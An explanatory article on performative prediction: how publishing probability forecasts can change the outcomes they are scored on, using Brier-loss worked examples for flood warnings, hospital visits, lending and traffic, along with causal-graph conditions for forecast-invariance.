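# Transportability of forecast scores when predictions themselves affect outcomes

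## How can publishing a forecast change the score it earns?

A forecast score measures how close stated probabilities came to what happened. Weather services, economists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments use these scores to compare forecasters and decide which ones to rely on. Many forecasts affect the outcomes they are later judged on, which researchers call performative prediction. The usual theory of scoring assumes that forecasts have no such effect, as is true of forecasts of tomorrow's rain. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) introduces the phenomenon with the example of a traffic service that predicts a route will be quiet, which leads drivers to switch to that route and fill it. The score of such a forecast depends partly on who saw it and what they did about it, so the problem of transportability is whether the score will hold in another place,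 or in the same place a year later.

On stormy evenings, a river office estimates the probability that the river will flood a low-lying street by morning. This probability is the forecast. A town crew reads it and decides whether to put up a temporary barrier, and this decision is the action. The outcome is 1 if the street floods and 0 if it stays dry. A deployment is one setting in which people make and use the forecast, with a particular audience, way of responding and version of the forecast. If the office keeps its forecasts private for a winter to see how good they are, that is one deployment. Publishing a forecast means showing it to people whose actions can affect the outcome. When the office starts sending its forecasts to the crew, it is publishing them, and a second deployment begins even if the forecasting method hasn't changed.

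### The Brier loss and its two parts

The score that matters most here comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome y. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the street floods and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 pays 0.25 every time. (Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

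Suppose the true probability of a flood is p. The expected loss is then

p(1−f)² + (1−p)f² = (p−f)² + p(1−p).

The first term on the right, the divergence, is the loss added by being wrong about p. The second, the irreducible loss, remains even for a correct forecast because the event itself is uncertain. It is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero when the outcome is certain.

A small example in Brier's paper shows both parts of the loss. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have given an average loss of 0.21, all of it irreducible. Forecasting 0.2 every time would have given 0.22, where the extra 0.01 is the squared gap between 0.2 and 0.3. The actual forecaster's average loss was 0.095, because the forecaster could tell the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well. The size of the irreducible part therefore depends on which occasions a forecaster can tell apart.

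Since p(1−p) does not contain f, a forecaster can lower the expected loss only by moving f towards p. The Brier loss is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if, for a forecaster who believes a distribution Q, no report has a better expected score than Q, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, which turns a loss of 0.25 into a score of −0.25.

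Forecasters were hedging, or "playing the system", and Brier wanted a rule of this kind so that the score would not push them into it. He had no reason to consider whether a forecast might influence the weather. In 1956, John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the passage. Propriety depends on McCarthy's assumption, because without it p can change with the forecast.

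### What publication can change

To express this formally, we need to separate what a forecast reveals from what it causes. High forecasts go with heavy storms, so an analyst who counts the floods on evenings with a forecast of 0.9 is measuring the effects of the storms and the crew's reaction together. The notation do(F), which Boeken and colleagues take from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, isolates the effect of the reaction. P(Y = 1 | do(F = 0.9)) is the probability of a flood if someone sets the forecast to 0.9 regardless of what the instruments show. If the forecasts stay in a drawer, do(F = 0.9) and do(F = 0.1) give the same probability of a flood, but they can give different probabilities if the crew reads the forecasts.

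Take one kind of evening and write R(f) for P(Y = 1 | do(F = f)). The expected Brier loss of publishing f becomes

(R(f)−f)² + R(f)(1−R(f)).

Now f appears in both terms, so changing the forecast can alter how wrong the forecaster is and how hard the outcome is to predict.

Publishing a forecast can affect outcomes in several ways, which matter differently for reusing its score. It can change the features of the cases. After an office has published flood risks for some years, homeowners may have sold their houses or raised the ground floors, so the office's later forecasts are for cases with different features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat such changes as part of performative prediction. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, sets them aside and studies outcome performativity, in which predictions change outcomes but not features. In Perdomo's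 heart disease example, a prediction based on someone's age and smoking history can change their treatment, and therefore the disease, but not their age or smoking history.

Publication can also change the action mix, meaning how often the crew puts up the barrier. This is usually the whole point of publishing.

Publishing a forecast can also change how likely an outcome is after a given action. Suppose the log shows that the street flooded on a quarter of the evenings when the barrier was up. Residents who have read a forecast of 0.9 may also clear the drains, while a crew that has read 0.55 may put the barrier up late and badly. The log records "barrier up" in both cases, although the chance of a flood differs.

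This last change matters most because reweighting old records can't correct for it. If only the cases or the mix of actions has shifted, an analyst with good records can reweight the old evenings to match the new proportions. But if publishing the number has changed the probability of a flood with the barrier up, the old records don't contain the new probability. Forecast-invariance rules out this change. It holds when the distribution of outcomes given the action is the same whatever forecast the office publishes.

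### A forecast that cannot be right

Publication can ruin a forecast's score even when forecast-invariance holds. Numbers from the talk *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) fit the flood case well. The bad outcome has probability 0.8 if nobody intervenes and 0.25 if somebody does, and people intervene exactly when the published forecast exceeds 0.5. The forecast is a single marginal probability, which does not specify whether people will intervene.

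No forecast the office publishes can be correct. If it publishes a probability above 0.5, the crew goes out and the probability drops to 0.25. If it publishes 0.5 or less, the barrier stays in the shed and the probability is 0.8.

| Published forecast | Barrier | Actual probability | Divergence | Irreducible loss | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | down | 0.80 | 0.3025 | 0.1600 | 0.4625 |
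| 0.50 | down | 0.80 | 0.0900 | 0.1600 | 0.2500 |
| 0.60 | up | 0.25 | 0.1225 | 0.1875 | 0.3100 |
| 0.80 | up | 0.25 | 0.3025 | 0.1875 | 0.4900 |

The lowest expected loss the office can get with a published forecast is 0.25, at a forecast of 0.5, and anyone can get that loss on any question by answering "fifty-fifty". A forecast of 0.8 was exactly right when it went unpublished, with an expected loss of 0.16. Publishing the same forecast under the same conditions raises its expected loss to 0.49, because the town cuts its chance of a flood by more than two thirds. The tripled loss doesn't mean that the office has become worse at forecasting.

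Boeken and colleagues call a forecast self-defeating when it causes itself to be incorrect. Their recurring example is Covid-19, where a forecast of many infections leads to distancing rules and therefore few infections, while a forecast of few infections leads to no rules and therefore many. A situation in which no forecast can be correct is called the prophet's dilemma.

A conditional forecast avoids this problem by giving one probability for each possible action. Here that is 0.8 with the barrier down and 0.25 with it up. Suppose the crew raises the barrier if the first number exceeds 0.5. The street then floods with probability 0.25, as forecast. If the truck breaks down and the barrier stays in the shed, the probability is 0.8, which also matches the forecast. Provided forecast-invariance holds, the pair is correct whatever the crew does, and its divergence is zero.

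The outcome tests only one forecast in the pair, the one for the action taken. If the crew always acts, an office that publishes 0.6 and 0.25 has the same expected loss, 0.1875, as one that publishes 0.8 and 0.25, even though its first number is badly off. Boeken and colleagues therefore call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every action that can occur once it is published, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the actions that cannot.

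### The 1954 results

Economists debated this problem long before the do(F) notation existed. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described, making accurate economic forecasting impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true, using market prices as their example. In a paper published the same year, Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may lead voters to shift toward the predicted winner or the predicted loser.

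Both papers show that a correct public forecast always exists if the public's reaction, R, is continuous. In the notation above, such a forecast is a fixed point of R, a value f with R(f) = f. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but school calculus is enough for a single probability. Because R(f) is a probability, R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. So R(f) − f is zero or higher at f = 0 and zero or lower at f = 1, and because it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in that range. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which must cross the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper.

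In the flood case, R is discontinuous. It is 0.8 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.25 for higher ones, so it jumps across the diagonal and never equals the forecast. Thresholds like this are common wherever a rule or a budget turns a probability into a yes-or-no decision.

The theorem applies again if the crew's reaction changes gradually with the forecast. For example, if the chance that the crew acts rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 0.4 to one at 0.6, there is a correct marginal forecast at about 0.507, with the barrier up on 53 percent of evenings. Its expected loss is 0.25. The conditional forecast, on the same evenings and with the same mix of actions, would have an expected loss of about 0.175, because it takes account of whether the barrier went up. So the 1954 papers were right that a correct public forecast can exist, but such a forecast won't necessarily score well.

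A reaction can also have several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which depositors read a published probability of a bank run before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling, meaning that publishing any one of them makes the actual probability of a run equal to the forecast. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, even though the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second.

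Later work has questioned the assumptions of the 1954 argument. A forecaster must know R to find the fixed point, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far the public will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different R and a different correct forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster ever finds. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

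By contrast, Perdomo proves in more recent work that a forecaster who may randomise can match forecasts to outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. In the flood case, the office could choose its forecast at random, publishing 0.50 on about 46 percent of evenings and 0.51 on the rest. The crew acts only on 0.51. The average forecast and the overall flood rate then agree, at about 0.505. But the street floods on 80 percent of the evenings with a forecast of 0.50 and on 25 percent of those with 0.51, and the expected loss is still about 0.25. Randomising loosens the meaning of "correct" more than it escapes the dilemma. Perdomo acknowledges that such forecasts can pass every continuous test of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

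### From one deployment to the next

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss of a newly deployed model into the loss it would have had under the old conditions and the change caused by deploying it. For the marginal forecast of 0.8, the first part is 0.16 and the second is 0.33. Scoring the forecasts over a winter when they are not published measures the first part but gives no information about the second.

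The conditional forecast does better, though its score also changes. Suppose the truck in one town is free on only half the evenings, so the barrier goes up half the time. The correct forecast, 0.8 without the barrier and 0.25 with it, has an expected loss of about 0.174 there. A second town has its own truck and always puts the barrier up. If the two probabilities are the same there, the expected loss is 0.1875, which is slightly worse even though the forecast is just as accurate. But residents of the second town may respond to the published numbers in ways that no log records, and this could change the chance of a flood behind the barrier to 0.1 or 0.4. The expected loss would then be 0.1125 or 0.2625, respectively. How well the first town's score predicts the second's therefore depends on whether the chance of a flood behind the barrier is still 0.25 when different people have read the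 forecast.

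## When does the relation between outcomes and actions survive publication?

Forecast-invariance requires the river office's two chances of a flood, 0.8 with the barrier down and 0.25 with it up, to stay the same whatever the office publishes. Boeken and colleagues write it as

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A the action and F the published forecast. To check the equation by brute force, someone would publish low forecasts on some evenings and high ones on others, regardless of the weather, and count the floods separately for "barrier up" and "barrier down". Under forecast-invariance, the flood rate with the barrier up is the same after low forecasts as after high ones, and so is the rate with the barrier down.

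The equation would still hold if publishing forecasts prevented many floods because the barrier went up on 10 percent of evenings after a low forecast and on 90 percent after a high one. Real forecasts also depend on the weather, so a fair comparison has to be among similar evenings. An appendix to the paper therefore adds features X, such as rainfall. The distribution of outcomes given both A and X must then be the same under every forecasting model.

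When forecast-invariance holds, P(Y | A) is the only conditional forecast that is correct for every action. Observational correctness covers the actions that can occur, those with P(A = a | do(F)) > 0, and counterfactual correctness covers those with P(A = a | do(F)) = 0. An action that never occurs provides no cases to count, so the paper defines the outcome's probability under that action as the probability that would result if someone forced the action.

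Because F appears in both definitions, a forecast helps determine which of its own numbers can be checked against outcomes. Suppose the crew raises the barrier whenever the barrier-down number exceeds 0.5. If that number is a mistaken 0.6, the crew raises the barrier and the mistake goes undetected. But if the office publishes 0.4 and 0.25, the barrier stays down, the street floods with probability 0.8, and the mistake counts in full. If the crew occasionally did the opposite of what the forecast suggested, both actions would have some chance of occurring after any forecast, so an observationally correct forecast would have to be fully correct.

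### Reading the arrows

Whether forecast-invariance is plausible depends on the routes by which a forecast can reach the outcome. A causal graph shows these routes as arrows, each standing for a direct influence. The simplest graph for a published forecast is a chain:

```
forecast F ──► action A ──► outcome Y
```

D-separation is a rule for working out from such a graph which variables are independent once the values of certain others are known. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, explains it as tracing paths. An analyst follows every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether something blocks it. Knowing the middle variable blocks a path that runs through a chain, as from F through A to Y, or through a common cause.

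A collider is a variable with two of the path's arrows pointing into it. Unlike other variables on the path, it blocks the path until the analyst learns its value or the value of something it affects. For example, a lamp that won't light may have a dead bulb or no power. Dead bulbs and power cuts are unrelated, but if someone knows the lamp won't light, finding that the bulb works makes a power cut more likely.

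In the chain above, the only path from F to Y runs through A, so the outcome is independent of the forecast once the action is known. If a second arrow ran directly from F to Y, the outcome could still depend on the forecast even after the action was known.

### The theorem and its proof

A graph fixes which variables can influence which, but leaves open how strongly and in what form, so many different causal models share the same graph. Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues concerns all the models compatible with a graph, on the assumption that action and outcome have no hidden common cause. It establishes that four statements are equivalent:

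1. In every one of these models, some conditional forecast is observationally correct.
2. In every one of these models, some conditional forecast is correct for all actions.
3. In every one of these models, forecast-invariance holds.
4. In the graph, A d-separates F from Y.

The fourth statement implies the third by Rule 3 of the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that involve interventions (Pearl, 2012, *The Do-Calculus Revisited*). Rule 3 allows an analyst to delete an intervention from an expression if, in a suitably pruned version of the graph, the variables already in the expression separate the intervention from the outcome. Deleting do(F) gives P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), which is forecast-invariance. The third statement implies the second because P(Y | A) is then a correct forecast, and the second implies the first by definition.

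The harder step is from the first statement back to the fourth. Boeken and colleagues show that if A does not separate F from Y, then at least one model with that graph has no observationally correct forecast. As they have ruled out hidden common causes, a failure of separation means that a chain of arrows leads from F to Y without passing through A. In the flood case, the forecast might influence a resident, who looks after a drain, which affects the flood. The proof builds a self-defeating mechanism along this bypass. Translated to the street, it works as follows:

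- If the published forecast gives a flood probability of 1 for at least one action, the resident clears the drain and the street stays dry.
- If it gives no such probability, the drain stays blocked and the street floods for certain.
- The barrier has no effect on the flood. It goes up on some evenings and stays down on others, whatever the forecast.

Every conditional forecast is now wrong. If it gives flooding a probability of 1 under either action, the street stays dry, so the forecast is wrong about that action. If it gives flooding a lower probability under both actions, the street is certain to flood, so the forecast is wrong about both.

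The first statement is about every model on the graph, so a single counterexample refutes it, even one in which residents behave as no real resident would. A forecaster who knows only which arrows exist, and finds a path that bypasses the recorded action, therefore cannot be sure that a correct forecast exists.

### Correct forecasts without invariance

A forecaster who knows more than the arrows show may still be able to publish a correct forecast when forecast-invariance fails. Suppose that residents clear their drains more diligently when the published probability g of a flood with the barrier up is higher, so that the actual chance of such a flood is 0.3 − 0.2g. Forecast-invariance fails because publishing 0.1 makes the chance 0.28, while publishing 0.5 makes it 0.20. But a forecast of 0.25 is correct, because 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. A correct forecast exists whenever the chance of a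 flood varies continuously with g, by the same fixed-point argument that Grunberg and Modigliani used for marginal forecasts.

A forecast that is correct in this way may be wrong in the next town. If residents there react twice as strongly, so that publishing a forecast g makes the chance 0.3 − 0.4g, then publishing 0.25 makes the chance 0.20, and the correct forecast is about 0.21. So a forecast can be correct, and score as well as any correct forecast would, even though the relation it describes holds for only one audience.

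Having several correct forecasts is a sign that forecast-invariance fails, since it allows only one. The bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues has three. It includes no recorded action, and the forecast affects the outcome through depositors' withdrawals. For instance, publishing a probability of 0.3 makes the actual probability of a run about 0.25. If the records included the share of deposits withdrawn, the probability of a run given that share might well be the same whatever forecast was published.

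Forecast-invariance can also hold by coincidence. A high forecast might lead some residents to clear their drains and others to stack sandbags that push water into the street, and the two effects could cancel exactly. Boeken and colleagues note that, because of such cancellations, a single model can be forecast-invariant even though its graph contains a bypass. There is little reason to expect the effects to cancel for a different audience.

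### Forecasts that act on people directly

Boeken and colleagues admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. One reason is that people often react to a forecast about themselves without waiting for an official decision. For example, a clinic might estimate the chance that a stroke patient still cannot walk unaided after six months, and record whether the patient receives a course of physiotherapy. If patients hear no forecast, the true chance with physiotherapy is 0.3. A patient who hears 0.6 becomes discouraged and skips the exercises between sessions, which raises the chance to 0.45, but the clinic records the same physiotherapy in both cases.

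Publishing a discouraging forecast can improve its expected Brier loss while making the patient's outlook worse. Suppose the forecast probability of a bad outcome is 0.6 and the true probability without publication is 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.30, of which 0.09 is divergence and 0.21 is irreducible. If publication moves the true probability halfway towards the forecast, to 0.45, the expected loss falls to 0.27.

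The same objection applies to the Covid-19 example of Boeken and colleagues. In their model, which they call stylised, a forecast affects infections only through the government's decision on distancing rules. But people who read that infections will rise sharply can cancel a dinner or work from home whatever the rules are. The number of infections without distancing rules would then depend on the published forecast.

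For some forecasts, a direct effect is hard to imagine. Boeken and colleagues cite projections of global temperature under different emission scenarios. Publishing a projection can change emissions, but it doesn't affect the atmosphere directly. Other cases fall between these extremes. For example, a risk score for a defendant awaiting trial may affect the defendant only through the judge's ruling. Statisticians call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

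### Records that are too coarse

The flood log records whether the barrier went up, but not whether it went up early or late. Suppose that with the barrier up, the chance of a flood is 0.15 if the crew starts early and 0.45 if it starts late. In the winter when forecasts were not published, the crew started early on two thirds of the evenings with the barrier up, so the logged flood rate for those evenings is 0.25. After publication, the crew always starts early when the forecast is 0.9, and the flood rate with the barrier up drops to 0.15. When the forecast is 0.55, the crew is in doubt until late in the evening, and the rate rises to 0.45.

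In a graph, this looks just like a direct effect, because the forecast influences the starting time, which influences the flood, and the path bypasses the variable in the log. In practice, though, someone can record the starting time. If the log distinguishes three actions, "early", "late" and "none", the relation between action and outcome is stable again. The Lucas critique describes a similar difficulty in economics, where the effect of a policy can depend on whether people expected it.

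Boeken and colleagues allow A to be a set of several variables, provided every path from the forecast to the outcome passes through at least one of them. They caution that this condition should be checked on the original graph, with the variables still separate, because combining them into a single "action" can make a path appear open when the separate variables would block it.

In principle, more detailed records could also restore forecast-invariance when a forecast affects the outcome directly. The clinic could ask patients how discouraged they feel and forecast the outcome for each combination of treatment and mood. Whether forecast-invariance holds therefore depends partly on what the clinic records. But a doctor can prescribe physiotherapy and can't choose the patient's mood, so the more detailed forecast is less useful for the decision it was meant to inform. It also needs more data,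 since every extra detail in A divides the old cases into smaller groups.

### Effects that depend on what others do

In a hypothetical town with a main road and a side road, a driver who takes the side road is late with probability 0.1 + 0.6s, where s is the share of drivers who take it. Normally a tenth of them do, so the chance of being late there is 0.16. Then a traffic service publishes a conditional forecast for each road. Half the drivers now take the side road, and the chance of being late there rises to 0.40. Each driver's record contains only the road and the arrival time, neither of which explains the change.

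Here, the forecast bypasses a driver's own action by influencing other people's choices. Those choices determine how crowded the road is, which affects each driver whichever road they pick. A randomised trial on an ordinary morning wouldn't reveal the problem. If the service sent a few randomly chosen drivers down the side road, it would correctly measure a chance of about 0.16, but only for light traffic.

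*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) assumes that cases are independent of one another once the forecasting model is fixed, so the prediction for one case cannot affect the features or outcome of another. The paper contrasts this with Chen and colleagues (2023), who allow such effects.

The remedy is to record s, the share of the town using the side road, and to make forecasts that depend on it, such as the chance of being late on the side road when half the town is using it. But s takes only one value each morning. A log of 10,000 drivers over 20 mornings has 10,000 outcomes but only 20 values of s. If all 20 are near a tenth, the log contains almost no evidence about what happens when s is a half.

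### Decision makers who know more than the records

The relation between outcomes and actions can shift after publication if the decision maker sees something that the records lack. This can happen even when the forecast affects outcomes only through the action, the action is recorded in full, and no case affects another.

Suppose a hospital wants to avoid readmissions and can send a nurse to visit half of its patients after they go home. Half the patients are at high risk and half are at low risk. A visit halves the chance of readmission, from 0.8 to 0.4 for high-risk patients and from 0.2 to 0.1 for low-risk patients. The nurses can tell at the bedside who is at high risk, and they visit exactly those patients. The hospital records who was visited and who was readmitted, but not who was at high risk.

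The readmission rate is 0.4 among patients with a visit, all of them high-risk, and 0.2 among the rest, all low-risk. A forecaster who publishes "0.4 with a visit, 0.2 without" is therefore observationally correct, with an expected Brier loss of 0.20. The hospital's director sees from the forecast that patients with a visit do worse, concludes that the nurses are choosing badly, and replaces their judgement with a lottery. High-risk and low-risk patients now have the same chance of a visit. The readmission rate becomes 0.25 with a visit (the average of 0.4 and 0.1) and 0.5 without one (the average of 0.8 and 0.2).

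| | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients | Observed rate when nurses choose | Observed rate under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a visit | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Without a visit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Half of the patients still get a visit, and a visit does as much for each patient as before, but both observed rates have changed and their order has reversed. The expected loss of the published forecast rises from 0.20 to 0.275, of which about 0.056 is divergence. Overall readmissions rise from 30 to 37.5 percent because half of the visits now go to people who need them less.

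Adding the risk group C to the graph shows where the trouble comes from:

```
forecast F ──► action A ──► outcome Y
                  ▲             ▲
                  └─ risk group C ─┘
```

The forecast F affects the outcome Y only through the action A, a visit. But A is a collider on the path from F through A and C to Y, because both the forecast and the risk group C influence who gets a visit. This path opens when an analyst looks only at visited patients. An analyst who learns that nurses chose the patients can infer that a visited patient is at high risk, whereas under a lottery the patient is equally likely to be in either risk group. Among visited patients, the forecast is informative about the outcome because it changed how the hospital selected them.

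Theorem 1 excludes hidden common causes of action and outcome, so it doesn't cover this graph, and a stronger failure is possible. Suppose the director imposes the lottery whenever the published number for visited patients exceeds 0.3 and otherwise leaves the choice to the nurses. The true rate is then 0.25 if the published number exceeds 0.3 and 0.4 if it doesn't. No published number can be right, so the prophet's dilemma arises again, even with a conditional forecast and no direct effect.

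### The observed relation and the causal effect

At the hospital, the readmission rate among patients who received a given action, P(Y | A), changed. The causal quantity P(Y | do(A)), the rate that would result if someone assigned the action to everyone, stayed the same. It is 0.25 if every patient gets a visit and 0.5 if none does, whether nurses or a lottery choose who gets one. The lottery's observed rates match these numbers because random selection removes the effect of risk group on who gets a visit.

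When the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and the action and outcome have no common cause, the observed relation between them matches the causal one. With a hidden common cause, the causal effect can be stable while the observed relation shifts. The observed relation can also be stable but misleading. If the nurses ignored all forecasts and kept visiting the high-risk patients, "0.4 with a visit, 0.2 without" would stay accurate and earn the same score every year. It would still mislead anyone deciding whether to send a nurse, and once someone acted on it, the selection of patients would change and the numbers would no longer be accurate.

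The relation is stable again once the risk group is recorded. Given both the risk group and the action, the readmission rates are the four numbers in the middle of the table, whether the nurses or the lottery chooses the patients. In the graph, knowing C blocks the path that knowing A opened. A forecast that uses those four rates has no divergence in either deployment. Its expected loss is 0.20 when the nurses choose and 0.1625 under the lottery, only because the mix of cases and actions differs.

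Boeken and colleagues (2024) call a set of variables a domain pivot if, once they are known, the outcome is independent of whether the forecast is in use. If action and outcome share a cause, the pivot has to include it. When an automated system combines a forecast with other inputs to make a decision, its operators can log those inputs, but a nurse's impression at the bedside is much harder to record. Nobody can test before publication whether the chosen variables are sufficient, because the new deployment has not yet produced any outcomes. The case for them therefore has to rest on knowledge of how people make the decisions.

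Even if the hospital recorded every patient's risk group perfectly, its old records would be missing some cases it needs. While the nurses chose who got visits, every high-risk patient got one and no low-risk patient did. The hospital can therefore use those records to estimate the 0.4 and the 0.2 but not the 0.8 or the 0.1, and it will need all four under the lottery.

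## What does each theory of performative prediction assume to be stable?

Forecast-invariance assumes that the relation between outcomes and actions is stable. Other theories of performative prediction assume that different things are stable, so what a forecaster can carry over from old data depends on the theory.

A lender is a useful test case because its forecasts can change almost everything it measures. It estimates the probability that a borrower will default and charges more interest when that probability is high. Higher interest makes repayment harder, so the forecasts change outcomes. Borrowers who learn how the model works may close credit cards before they apply, so the forecasts can change features too.

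Strategic classification studies people who change their features to get a better prediction. In outcome performativity, predictions change outcomes while features stay fixed. The general framework of performative prediction, from 2020, allows both kinds of change.

| Theory | What a new model can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| General framework (2020) | Features and outcomes | The data that results from using any given model |
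| Strategic classification | Features | Outcomes, either for each person or given the features |
| Outcome performativity | Outcomes | The features, and the chance of the outcome given the features and the prediction |
| Forecast-invariance | The action mix, and outcomes through it | The chance of the outcome given the action |

### A map from models to data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the general framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Its central idea is the distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying it. D(θ) is the distribution for a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts). The model's performative risk is its expected loss on data from D(θ).

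A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), the data produced by deploying the stable model. An analyst can check stability using only that data, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would produce.

The 2020 paper's example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction can be adapted to lending. Suppose half of borrowers are riskier and half are safer. If everyone pays the same interest, the riskier ones default with probability 0.7 and the safer ones with probability 0.3. A model forecasts a default probability of 0.5 + θ for riskier borrowers and 0.5 − θ for safer ones. Interest rates rise and fall with the forecasts, which changes the actual probabilities to 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The two groups are symmetric, so the losses below apply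 to both.

| Forecast for riskier borrowers | Actual probability | Divergence | Irreducible loss | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.83 (optimal) | 0.77 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

A lender that starts with equal rates learns to forecast 0.70 for riskier borrowers. Acting on this forecast raises their default rate to 0.74. The lender retrains on the new data and forecasts 0.74, which raises the rate to 0.748, and further rounds approach 0.75. At 0.75, retraining returns the same model. The optimal forecast has a lower loss even though it is wrong, because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict.

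Retraining doesn't always converge like this. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence depends on how strongly the model affects the data. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a distance d moves the distribution by at most εd. They measure that movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of soil.

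The condition also requires that the loss's curvature in the parameters be at least γ everywhere (strong convexity) and that its slope change by at most β per unit of change in the data or the parameters (smoothness). Greater curvature limits how far the best parameters move when the data shift. If ε < γ/β, they move less than the deployed parameters did, so retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round shrinks the remaining distance to at most εβ/γ of what it was. In the lending example, each round leaves a fifth of the distance.

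Retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions does not hold. If the loss is linear in the parameters, the best model always lies at an extreme, and the paper constructs a case where retraining jumps between the two extremes forever, no matter how weakly the data react. If all the assumptions hold and the loss also changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one.

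Measuring sensitivity by parameters is awkward for neural networks because two networks with quite different parameters can make the same predictions, and borrowers react only to the predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters.

The framework of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the map from models to distributions is fixed, so using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), the basic setting has no memory, and the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. This assumption may fail in practice, for example if borrowers remember last year's model. The framework also leaves out the case in which nobody uses a model, as Boeken and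 colleagues pointed out in 2024, so it can't represent the effect of going from private forecasts to published ones.

A stable model fits the data produced when it is used as well as any model of its type can. If the type is flexible enough, as in the lending example, its forecasts also match the actual probabilities, but that match depends on how those borrowers respond to the model. Suppose the lender takes its stable model to a country where the law requires equal interest rates. Riskier borrowers there default with probability 0.70, while the model still forecasts 0.75. The expected loss rises from 0.1875 to 0.2125. Of this increase, 0.0225 comes from defaults being harder to predict and 0.0025 from the forecast being wrong.

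Nothing in the lender's data at home indicated this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they bring about never contradict them. They also note that this makes stability easy to check by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and seeing whether the result is any better. Passing that check doesn't show what loss a different model would have, or what loss the same model would have among different people.

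### When people change their features

In strategic classification, an institution announces a model and people then change their features to get a better result. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of their framework. To generate the data, they draw a person with features x and outcome y, let the person choose new features by weighing a better prediction against the cost of changing, and record the new features with the old outcome. The performatively optimal classifier is the one that does best once people have adapted to it.

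In their simulations, Perdomo and colleagues used a dataset of credit histories and let borrowers change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Each borrower's default status stayed the same as in the original data. The simulations also make more specific assumptions about people than the general framework does. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) observes, strategic models start from what people want, while performative prediction assumes only that the data respond smoothly.

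Researchers often summarise strategic classification by saying that the distribution of features, P(X), changes while the distribution of outcomes given features, P(Y | X), stays the same. Assuming that each person's outcome stays fixed is different, and the difference matters for reusing a score. Suppose half of all borrowers have many credit cards and default with probability 0.3, and the other half have few cards and default with probability 0.1. A lender that forecasts these probabilities has an expected Brier loss of 0.15. Then a third of the borrowers with many cards, who are no riskier or safer than the rest of that group, close some of them to look better.

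If closing cards doesn't change people's ability to repay, each person's outcome stays fixed. But the default rate among people who now have few cards rises to 0.15, because the group includes newcomers who still default with probability 0.3. The old forecast is wrong for this group, and its expected loss is about 0.157. If having fewer cards makes people less likely to default, the newcomers default with probability 0.1, and P(Y | X) stays the same. The forecast remains correct and its expected loss falls to 0.13, which the lender could have calculated from the old records and the new proportions.

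### When only outcomes change

Outcome performativity instead assumes that features are stable and that predictions change only outcomes. Kim and Perdomo (2023) named it in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. Their main example is the early warning systems that US school districts use to find students at risk of not graduating. A student may get extra help because of a prediction, and that help can change whether the student graduates.

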